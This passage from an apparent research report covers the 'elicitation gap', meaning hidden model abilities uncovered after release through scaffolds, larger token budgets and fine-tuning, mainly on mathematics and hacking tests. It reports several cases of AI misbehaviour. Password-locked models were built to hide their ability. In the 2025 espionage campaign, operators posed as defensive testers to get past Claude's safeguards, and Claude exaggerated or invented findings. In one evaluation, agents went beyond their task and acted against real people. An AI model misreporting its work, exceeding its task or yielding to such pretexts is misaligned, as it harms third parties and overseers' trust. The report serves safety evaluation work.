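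| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |

### Why the gains do not multiply

A model with the first four improvements in the table should not be expected to match one trained with 120,000 times the compute, although their gains multiply to slightly more than that (26 × 9 × 20 × 26). Each gain was measured against a plain model, and the improvements partly fix the same weaknesses. If written steps have already removed most of a model's arithmetic errors, a calculator has fewer left to remove. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish for this reason, but found few studies that measured improvements both separately and together.

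The factors for one model in their survey, Minerva, varied widely between tests. Its developers fine-tuned PaLM on scientific papers, then had it answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. On GSM8K, the estimated gain was a factor of 5 from fine-tuning alone and 6 with the vote, so the vote multiplied the gain by 1.2. On MATH, a harder test, the estimates were 1,700 and 1.2 million, so the vote multiplied the gain by about 700. Davidson and colleagues said some of these estimates seemed implausibly high. A very large estimate may mean only that making the plain model bigger hardly helped on that test.

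The survey probably overstates the typical gain in other ways too. The inventors of a method tend to report the benchmarks where it does well. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting with newer models, they got smaller figures.

The survey's results also conflict less with METR's than they seem to. Many of the models it covers had little or no post-training, like the raw GPT-4, and it counts training a model to follow instructions as an improvement. Much of the improvement it measures therefore comes from work that developers now do before release.

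### Experiments in which the hidden ability was known

METR could not say how much of GPT-4's ability remained unused, because nobody knew the model's true limit. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by hiding the ability themselves. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the ability without using the password. Because they knew the score with the password, they could calculate exactly how far each method fell short:

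shortfall = score with the password − score after elicitation.

Fine-tuning on good sample answers worked best. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single sample was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. When the samples came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the true limit, however many samples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakens Anthropic's test for dangerous abilities in Claude 3, which involved fine-tuning the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

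They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no sample answers, only a signal of whether an answer is right or wrong. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding but did much worse in mathematics. There, the locked model had been trained to imitate a model so bad at the subject that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

These hidden abilities may be easier to recover than natural ones. In a small-scale version of the experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many samples as models that acquired it later. The experiments also leave out tools and scaffolds, so even a method that fully recovered the hidden abilities would not measure everything users could add.

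### The dispute over unused ability

Davidson and colleagues predicted that people would keep finding cheap ways to improve existing models. A better scaffold nearly doubled GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which suggests that they were right. The opposing view is that developers now train models with reinforcement learning on huge numbers of tasks with checkable answers, which brings out most of what a clever scaffold would have added.

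METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) supports the opposing view. It tested sceptics' suggestion that METR was underestimating models by using its own scaffolds instead of commercial coding agents, which companies had spent far more effort improving. It compared the time horizons of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 when run with METR's scaffolds and with the commercial agents. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate.

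Opus 4.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. GPT-5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model suggest and rate several actions before each step. METR randomly resampled its results many times to compare the scaffolds. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

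The commercial agents were at some disadvantage because their makers designed them to work with a person who checks their work along the way. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although there was no user. METR thought small changes might make both agents moderately better but doubted the improvement would be large.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an elaborate agent resolved 9 of 353 open statements based on problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic agent, which alternated between writing a proof and checking it by computer, resolved the same nine but cost more on the hardest. A scaffold that only saves money can still raise a score on a test with a fixed budget, because it gets further before the money runs out.

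The ARC result and METR's comparison are compatible. METR compared competent scaffolds with each other, while the official ARC scaffold deleted reasoning that the model needed for its next move. The performance gap between two set-ups can be very large if one withholds something the model needs, but seems to be small if neither does. The ARC gap arose even though a computer can check whether a player has won the game.

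The case for reinforcement learning is weakest when the model hardly ever succeeds at a task during training, as the mathematics experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues showed, and when no computer can mark the work, as is often true of scientific research. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) warns that results can depend on fine details of the first prompt and the follow-up replies, which makes them hard to reproduce. An evaluator who tries only one wording could easily miss an ability that a patient scientist would find.

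### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides a public, dated record of what people have done with AI models, and others can check the answers. Erdős alone left thousands of questions, and a website tracks which are still open.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced the most famous early result, a model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), this was an internal model unavailable to the public. On August 1, OpenAI announced ten more advances by another unreleased model. Neither case was a late discovery, because OpenAI knew about the ability before any user could have found it.

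In March 2026, two outsiders, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got GPT-5.4 Pro, then a new OpenAI model, to solve a conjecture about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian and Paul Larson had published the conjecture in 2019 and had tried several times to solve it without success. Barreto and Price used a series of prompts they had developed while working on Erdős problems, according to AI Beat's *When an AI writes the math paper* (2026).

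Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* gives good reason to doubt that the two men steered the model to the answer. Epoch, a research group that had included the conjecture in a benchmark of unsolved problems, ran other models on it in its own scaffold. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and the standard GPT-5.4 all solved it at least some of the time. Models from three companies therefore had this ability, but people learned of it only after somebody had obtained the first solution.

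Outsiders did not always need expertise. Hi-News.ru's *Как ChatGPT решил задачу, над которой математики бились 60 лет* (2026) reported on May 1 that a 23-year-old with no mathematical training had given ChatGPT an Erdős problem about 60 years old and received a proof in 80 minutes. The amateur only chose the problem and asked ChatGPT to solve it. The mathematician Terence Tao confirmed the result.

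### The Jacobian conjecture

The best-known result from a released model is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude Fable 5 found on July 19, 2026. Anthropic had made the model public only a few weeks earlier, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

The conjecture, which dates in its current form from 1939, concerns functions made of polynomials that move each point of a space to another point. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a function stretches or folds the space around each point. The conjecture said that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function can always be reversed. Fable's counterexample sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with the coordinates

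(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires. But it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, but still open in two.

Anyone who knows calculus can check the counterexample quickly, but finding it was harder. Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a general function of this size has 120 adjustable numbers, while keeping the determinant constant imposes 1,299 equations, so a blind search would be very unlikely to succeed.

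Experts chose the problem and ran the model. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the conjecture to Levent Alpöge, who gave it to Fable. Alpöge works at Anthropic and had spent a decade using algorithms on problems of this kind, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. The discovery was therefore made after release, but by an employee of the company that built the model. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that models are "abysmal" at thinking of good questions. If so, some abilities will not be found until a person thinks of the right question.

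### Whether scores at release foretold the results

Test scores did predict the general trend. When Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced its benchmark of unsolved problems, models were already solving problems written to challenge the best human experts. Epoch thought models would probably soon solve some problems that no human had solved. But the scores did not indicate which problems would be solved or by whom.

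Testing is difficult partly because a single run is a noisy measurement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across both. Counting the second run therefore raised its score from 13% to 17% without any new method.

Public successes can't supply the missing forecast either, because they are a biased sample. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites Tao's complaint that people announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows how many problems they tried. The cost and the amount of human help are often unknown too. For example, the engineer Colin Snyder built a system that runs up to 20 agents in parallel, each using GPT-5.6 with its own server and a large library of proven theorems. Snyder lists proposed solutions to 27 Erdős problems, but without a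 run of plain GPT-5.6 on the same problems, we can't tell how much the system added.

Adamczewski and Bloom therefore built a controlled test. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, picked 68 of the most interesting and difficult conjectures from 652 problems that were open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. It had to write a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the four other models solved none.

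By the rule of three that drug researchers use, a score of zero in 68 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 3/68, or about 4.4%. A model with that rate on all 652 open problems would solve about 29 of them, and probably more, since Bloom had chosen the hardest ones for the test. A model could therefore fail every problem on the test and still solve many others once people tried it on the rest.

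*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been settled by October 29. OpenAI had released more than 700 proofs that month, which settled many of the conjectures at once, and Epoch had made further attempts with larger budgets or different agents. Epoch lists these separately from the official runs and does not count them towards any model's score, so the 25% total cannot be taken as Astra's true score. Astra's elicitation gap would include only the conjectures that people later solved with the same weights, so the rise from two to 17 is an upper limit on the gap so far.

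## Hacking tests repeated with larger budgets

When METR tested GPT-4 in 2024, using more than 500,000 tokens per attempt did not improve its results. Testers could therefore set a low limit on the text a model reads and writes, called its token budget, and miss very little. For hacking tasks, this stopped being true around November 2025. In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. AISI ran the experiment with Irregular, an AI security company, and describes it in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

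The testers mostly let the models keep working. They also added a tool that condensed the earlier part of an attempt when the whole attempt became too long for a model to take in at once. Anyone with access to a model and enough money could do the same after release, so the extra successes are part of the elicitation gap.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text called the flag. Each task tests a narrow skill, such as attacking a website, breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code.

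A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which the attacker must chain many steps together. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small company. To steal data from a protected internal database, the model must complete 32 steps, including scouting the network, stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, although an earlier paper on the same range estimated 14. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

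### How a score becomes a curve

An ordinary test gives a model one budget and reports one score. AISI instead sets a very high budget and records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget b is then

C(b) = attempts that succeeded within b tokens ÷ all attempts.

Suppose a model makes five attempts. Four succeed, after 1, 4, 12 and 40 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The model scores 20% at a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 80% at 50 million. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million would report 20% and have no sign that a larger budget would raise the score.

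In AISI's first study, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The institute gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add roughly 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed nearly 50 million.

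The rise isn't always so gradual. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that succeeded in 1 of 48 attempts at construction tasks when it could write 115,000 tokens, and in 32 of 62 when it could write twice as many. With the smaller budget, it ran out of tokens before it produced anything. A tester who saw only the first result would probably have concluded that the model couldn't do the tasks.

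### The same models on seven benchmarks

Hacking might have been a special case, so AISI researchers repeated the exercise in other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five of the attempts, the software reported after each submission whether the answer was right (or, for medical answers, how many points it had earned). In the other five, the software reported only that it had saved the answer.

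The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the level typical of published tests. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
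| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens and reports that increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. The size of the gain therefore depends on how low the original limit was. The FrontierMath figures are the least certain, because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems and the gains differed widely between models.

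The scoring was also generous. A task counted as solved if any of the submitted answers was right, even when neither the model nor a user without an answer key could tell which one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks.

For hacking, the team reused earlier AISI results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and from five models on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million. To judge whether a curve had levelled off, they calculated its slope at the largest budget,

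g = [C(b) − C(b/2)] / log₁₀(2),

which is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treated anything below 1 as levelling off, so the last doubling had to add less than about 0.3 points. On the capture-the-flag tasks, none of the ten models had levelled off at 50 million tokens. The scores at that budget were still lower bounds.

Newer models gained more from each increase in the token budget. According to AISI, older models soon lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly, so extra tokens mostly added cost. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder capture-the-flag tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. A budget that was large enough to test last year's model may therefore be too small to test this year's.

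### An attack in 32 steps

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026 on the hacking test The Last Ones. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased their progress by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to obtain this gain.

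The 59% appears to be a relative increase in steps completed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, and 59% more would be 15.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* later reported that, in runs of up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Increasing the token budget tenfold therefore added about six steps to Opus 4.6's average, as much as the gap between the two models at the larger budget.

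Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, in three of its ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten and also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten. The later version had different weights, so its improvement isn't a late discovery about the earlier version. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI has a plausible explanation for such a minimum. It looked at 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and took the cheapest successful run on each by any model. The tokens needed rose with the time h that a skilled person would take, roughly as

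tokens ≈ c × h^a,

where c is a constant and a lies between 0.7 and 1. If a task takes a person twice as long, a model needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and for dangerous abilities those may be the most important. The relationship is loose, however, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

### Converting the gap into months

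AISI also estimated how the budget affects the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks, using a success rate of 80%. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the horizon was about 2 hours. With 50 million it was about 14 hours, seven times as long. Horizons grow by repeated doubling as companies release new models, so the gap can be expressed as the time that progress would take to close it:

delay = log₂(14/2) × doubling time ≈ 2.8 × doubling time.

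AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the horizon, measured with 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the larger budget raised the horizon as much as about 13 months of progress would. Leaving out any single model changes the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the 13-month figure to between 12 and 14 months.

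Using a more recent trend changes the answer. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the horizon grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Dividing 4.7 months by 1.6 gives a doubling time of 2.9 months and a delay of about 8 months. But this calculation mixes two periods, because the 60% compares two trends from the past year, both faster than the 4.7-month trend. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times for both.

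| Trend | Doubling time | Time for 2.8 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to February 2026, 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months | 13 months |
| Past year's models, 2.5 million tokens | 67 to 91 days | 6 to 8 months |
| Past year's models, 50 million tokens | 40 to 50 days | 4 to 5 months |

The last two rows measure different delays. The low-budget trend estimates how long it will take for a new model to reach 14 hours on a test that stops at 2.5 million tokens. A developer who relied on that test would see the ability six to eight months after people could get it by paying for more tokens. The high-budget trend estimates how long ago the best models, given 50 million tokens, first reached 2 hours. By that measure, the low-budget test shows the abilities that models had four or five months ago.

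The figure of six to eight months is more useful for a release decision because it shows how late the warning would come. The 13-month figure is based on a slower trend that newer models have already exceeded.

All of these figures are rough. AISI's longest hacking task takes a person about 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the test. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on them. The lower figure is uncertain too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with only 2.5 million tokens, which shows that the time a person needs for a task is a poor predictor of how hard it is for a model.

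The sevenfold rise also describes the frontier as a whole, whereas the elicitation gap concerns one unchanged model. AISI gives one such case, a recent model whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours between the same two budgets. That sixfold rise is 2.6 doublings, which would again take about six to eight months at the past year's low-budget rate.

A separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, supports this. It measured horizons at a success rate of 50% instead of 80%, and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of about three hours with 2 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, adds that the horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran the failed tasks with 10 million tokens.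 At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain is equivalent to about ten months of progress. Some of it may be luck, because the researchers reran only the failures and didn't check whether the model would repeat its successes.

### Where more tokens help less

Longer attempts hardly helped in medicine, where all six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, as it can by running code or trying out an attack. A model that gives medical advice gets no such signal. McFadyen and colleagues add that the limit may lie in the scaffold or the scoring, and one of their results supports this caution. When they divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted only the best, the share of medical answers above a set mark rose from 50% to 78%, although someone would still have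 to recognise the best answer.

Longer attempts can also bring diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but each tenfold increase in tokens eventually brought a smaller gain than the one before, and it then became more effective to spend tokens on new attempts. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), where agents tried to improve other models, about 90% of the improvement on grade-school mathematics came in the first half of the budget. On harder tasks, agents used the extra tokens to refine their original strategy but did not find a better one.

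Feedback may have inflated some of the scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, telling the models whether they were right nearly doubled the gain from a larger budget. The hacking tests all told the model when it had succeeded, so there are no results without feedback to compare them with. Feedback probably inflated the hacking scores less, since a real attacker who has broken into a database can usually see the data. But a model on a cyber range also knows that a route to the goal exists, which a real attacker may not know.

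The ranges are also easier than most real networks because no defenders respond to an intrusion and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alert. An attack that takes 30 million tokens gives a real security team many chances to notice it. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests, partly because models may soon solve nearly all the capture-the-flag tasks.

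AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports results from a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards against hacking switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the difference here came from newer models.

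### What the tests cost

A single attempt costs little, even with a large budget. In AISI's first study, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular limited its runs to 1,000 steps and paid from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. Antipov (2026) reports in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* that even on Zero Energy, the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

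At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model. That is a small sum for a large AI company, but the total grows with every version, scaffold and budget that the testers want to compare.

An attacker would care more about the cost of each success. Irregular proposes measuring this as

cost per success = cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes.

A larger budget for each attempt can lower the cost per success. If ten short attempts cost $2 each and one succeeds, that success has cost $20. If ten longer attempts cost $10 each and six succeed, each success has cost about $17. Beyond some point the cost per success rises again, because the remaining attempts have already gone wrong and more tokens only prolong them. AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise in their own results. A tester can use the lowest point to identify the budget an economical attacker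 would choose, but a state that badly wanted to get into one network might pay far more.

As prices fall, more people will be able to afford larger budgets, though this happens more slowly for any one model than a common figure suggests. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Much of that fall can come from newer models that reach the same score with less computing, so it does not mean that the tokens of a model released last year now cost a thirteenth as much. To forecast how soon larger budgets will become affordable for one released model, a developer would need the price of that model's tokens or, for an open-weight model, the cost of running it.

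Long hacking tests also carry risks. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with live monitoring of each run and tighter limits on internet access.

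### What published results leave out

McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on the seven benchmarks, including papers, leaderboards and companies' reports on their own models. Of these, 42 (69%) gave no token budget and 57 (93%) gave no cost limit. Without the token budget, readers cannot tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it ran out of tokens.

Academic papers are no better at describing other settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. An AI model extracted the details, working from the full text for about a quarter of the papers. Only 18.4% of the papers gave the date of the test. Of those that tested a model that can reason at length, only 21.2% reported whether this feature was on. Of those that tested a model that can use tools, 5.6%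 reported whether it had any.

In the audit, 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every setting applicable to their model. The share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. The audit did not check whether papers reported token budgets, so even those 36 could have left out the setting that raised AISI's estimate from 2 hours to 14.

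AISI now tests models at several token budgets and reports how success changes between them. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. Below that point, a failure is weak evidence of the model's limits. For the newest models on hacking tasks, AISI may have to use well over 50 million tokens per attempt to find this budget.

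## Hacking systems built around released models

A larger token budget lets an existing system run for longer. People can also build a better system around a released model by adding tools, instructions and a way to divide up the work. Systems built this way for hacking have exposed different faults in earlier tests. Some tests gave a model too low a score, and the same model later did much better on the same tasks. Others left out a task that turned out to matter, or covered each ability separately but not the combination that somebody later built.

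### Better agents on two old benchmarks

InterCode-CTF consists of 100 capture-the-flag tasks that *InterCode* (2023) took from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice site. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in 2023. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81. That September, EnIGMA, an agent with specially designed interactive tools, solved 72 of the 100. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported that a much simpler agent from Palisade Research had solved 81 of 85, or 95%.

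These results come from different models, so the rise from 40% to 95% does not measure what a better agent adds. In the Palisade team's own comparisons, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with the 2023 agent and one attempt per task, fewer than the 40 that the older GPT-4 solved. With the new agent and five attempts per task, GPT-4o solved 79. Having a newer model, o1-preview, write the plans added only two more. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the agent and the extra attempts. The new agent had more turns, a fuller record of its earlier commands and the usual security tools, and it wrote down its reasoning before each command.

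That is an elicitation gap of 62 percentage points for GPT-4o, and it appeared within four months of the tested version, which dates from August 2024. The gap would probably be smaller on new tasks, because the team spent several weeks improving the agent while watching its score on these tasks. When the team told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right, so some answers may also have been in the training data. Memorised answers would have helped the old agent too, though.

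Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in widely used software, had found a similar gap in June 2024. Glazunov and Brand (2024) reran two sets of tests from Meta's CyberSecEval 2. Meta had shown each model a program's source code and asked for an input that would break it, in a format that left no room for reasoning. Project Zero's system, Naptime, let the model reason, browse the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Each row of the table gives one model's scores out of 100.

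| Test | Model | Original set-up, one attempt | Original set-up, repeated attempts | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | GPT-4o | 31 | 51 (10 attempts) | 93 (5 attempts) |
| Meta, buffer overflow | GPT-4 Turbo | 2 | 20 (20 attempts) | 100 (20 attempts) |
| Meta, buffer overflow | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 19 (20 attempts) | 21 (20 attempts) |
| Meta, memory corruption | GPT-4 Turbo | 12 | 32 (20 attempts) | 55 (20 attempts) |

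The memory-corruption scores come from a corrected version of the test that removed an accidental shortcut that had made some problems easy. The repeated attempts on that test also had better crash detection.

Repeated attempts explain part of each gain. The tools helped GPT-4 Turbo a great deal but GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly at all, and Glazunov and Brand thought that smaller models struggled to combine so many steps. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a flaw, raised its buffer-overflow score from 26 to 72.

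Both benchmarks had recorded a wrong score, but correcting it did not change the practical verdict much. Glazunov and Brand still thought these tools needed substantial progress before they could help working security researchers. Much of a researcher's work is deciding where to look for flaws, whereas a benchmark program always contains one.

Google's next system, Big Sleep, attempted that missing task. Later in 2024, it found an unknown flaw in the database software SQLite, in time for the developers to fix it before release, according to Willison in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. Goemans and colleagues call Big Sleep the first agent based on a language model to discover a previously unknown flaw of this kind. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had also been in the Naptime tests, so a new generation of model does not explain the discovery. But we can't tell how much the system added from one success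 without a run of the plain model on the same code. Hasnain, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, quotes the team's caution that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, in a campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded, and Particle.news' *Anthropic Says China-Linked Hackers Used Claude to Run Largely Autonomous Cyber-Espionage* puts the number at four.

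The group mostly used standard open-source security tools. It built its own software to divide an attack into small technical jobs, assign them to copies of Claude and track progress over several days. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were doing defensive tests, which got them past the model's safeguards but did not make the model more capable.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In one example, a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude 1 to 4 hours. The percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not say whether it counted actions, hours or something else. If it counted actions, any program that makes several requests a second would have a large share.

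Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A little checking by people can make a large difference. Errors compound over the stages of an attack as they do over the steps of an arithmetic problem, so a model that gets each of five stages right 60% of the time would succeed alone in only about 8% of attacks. If a person notices each failure and has the model try once more, the success rate at each stage rises to 1 − 0.4² = 84%, and the whole attack succeeds in

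0.84^5 ≈ 42%

of cases. A test of the model on its own would give only the lower figure. Companies that tried newer models for defence also got the best results when experienced researchers worked alongside them, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

### What the tests at release had covered

Anthropic has not named the model in its account of the campaign, so we cannot make an exact comparison with the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had been available since May 2025. Opus 4.1, which Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes as an updated Opus 4, had been available since August.

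Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists tests of attacks on websites, networks, encryption and compiled programs. Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench, according to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that on a separate set of 48 challenges, Opus 4 solved 31 and Sonnet 4 solved 25. The tests also included simulations of complex networks, according to Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025).

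If the group used one of these models, Anthropic already knew that it could do many of the individual jobs. The test results do not show what would happen when a team of people directed many copies against 30 real organisations. The campaign therefore shows known abilities combined in an untested way. It is not evidence that a score was wrong, because it did not repeat the tasks that were scored. Anthropic writes that it had expected these abilities to develop, but that how quickly they did so at scale stood out.

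Particle.news reported that outside experts pressed for technical indicators. These are details, such as the internet addresses and files used in an attack, that other defenders can look for in their own records. Anthropic's 13-page report contains none. Anthropic says in the report that it gave information to the authorities and affected organisations, but this does not let anyone else check its account. An AI expert at Meta also disagreed with the account, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*.

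MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, now lists the campaign and attributes it to a group with a "likely China nexus". The entry closely follows Anthropic's description, so it adds little independent confirmation. The estimate of 80 to 90% still depends on Anthropic's reading of its own records.

People who misuse Claude have continued to rely mainly on its widely available models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, scams and influence campaigns. These operations involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case involved a model of the stronger Fable or Mythos class.

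### Repeating Mythos Preview's discoveries

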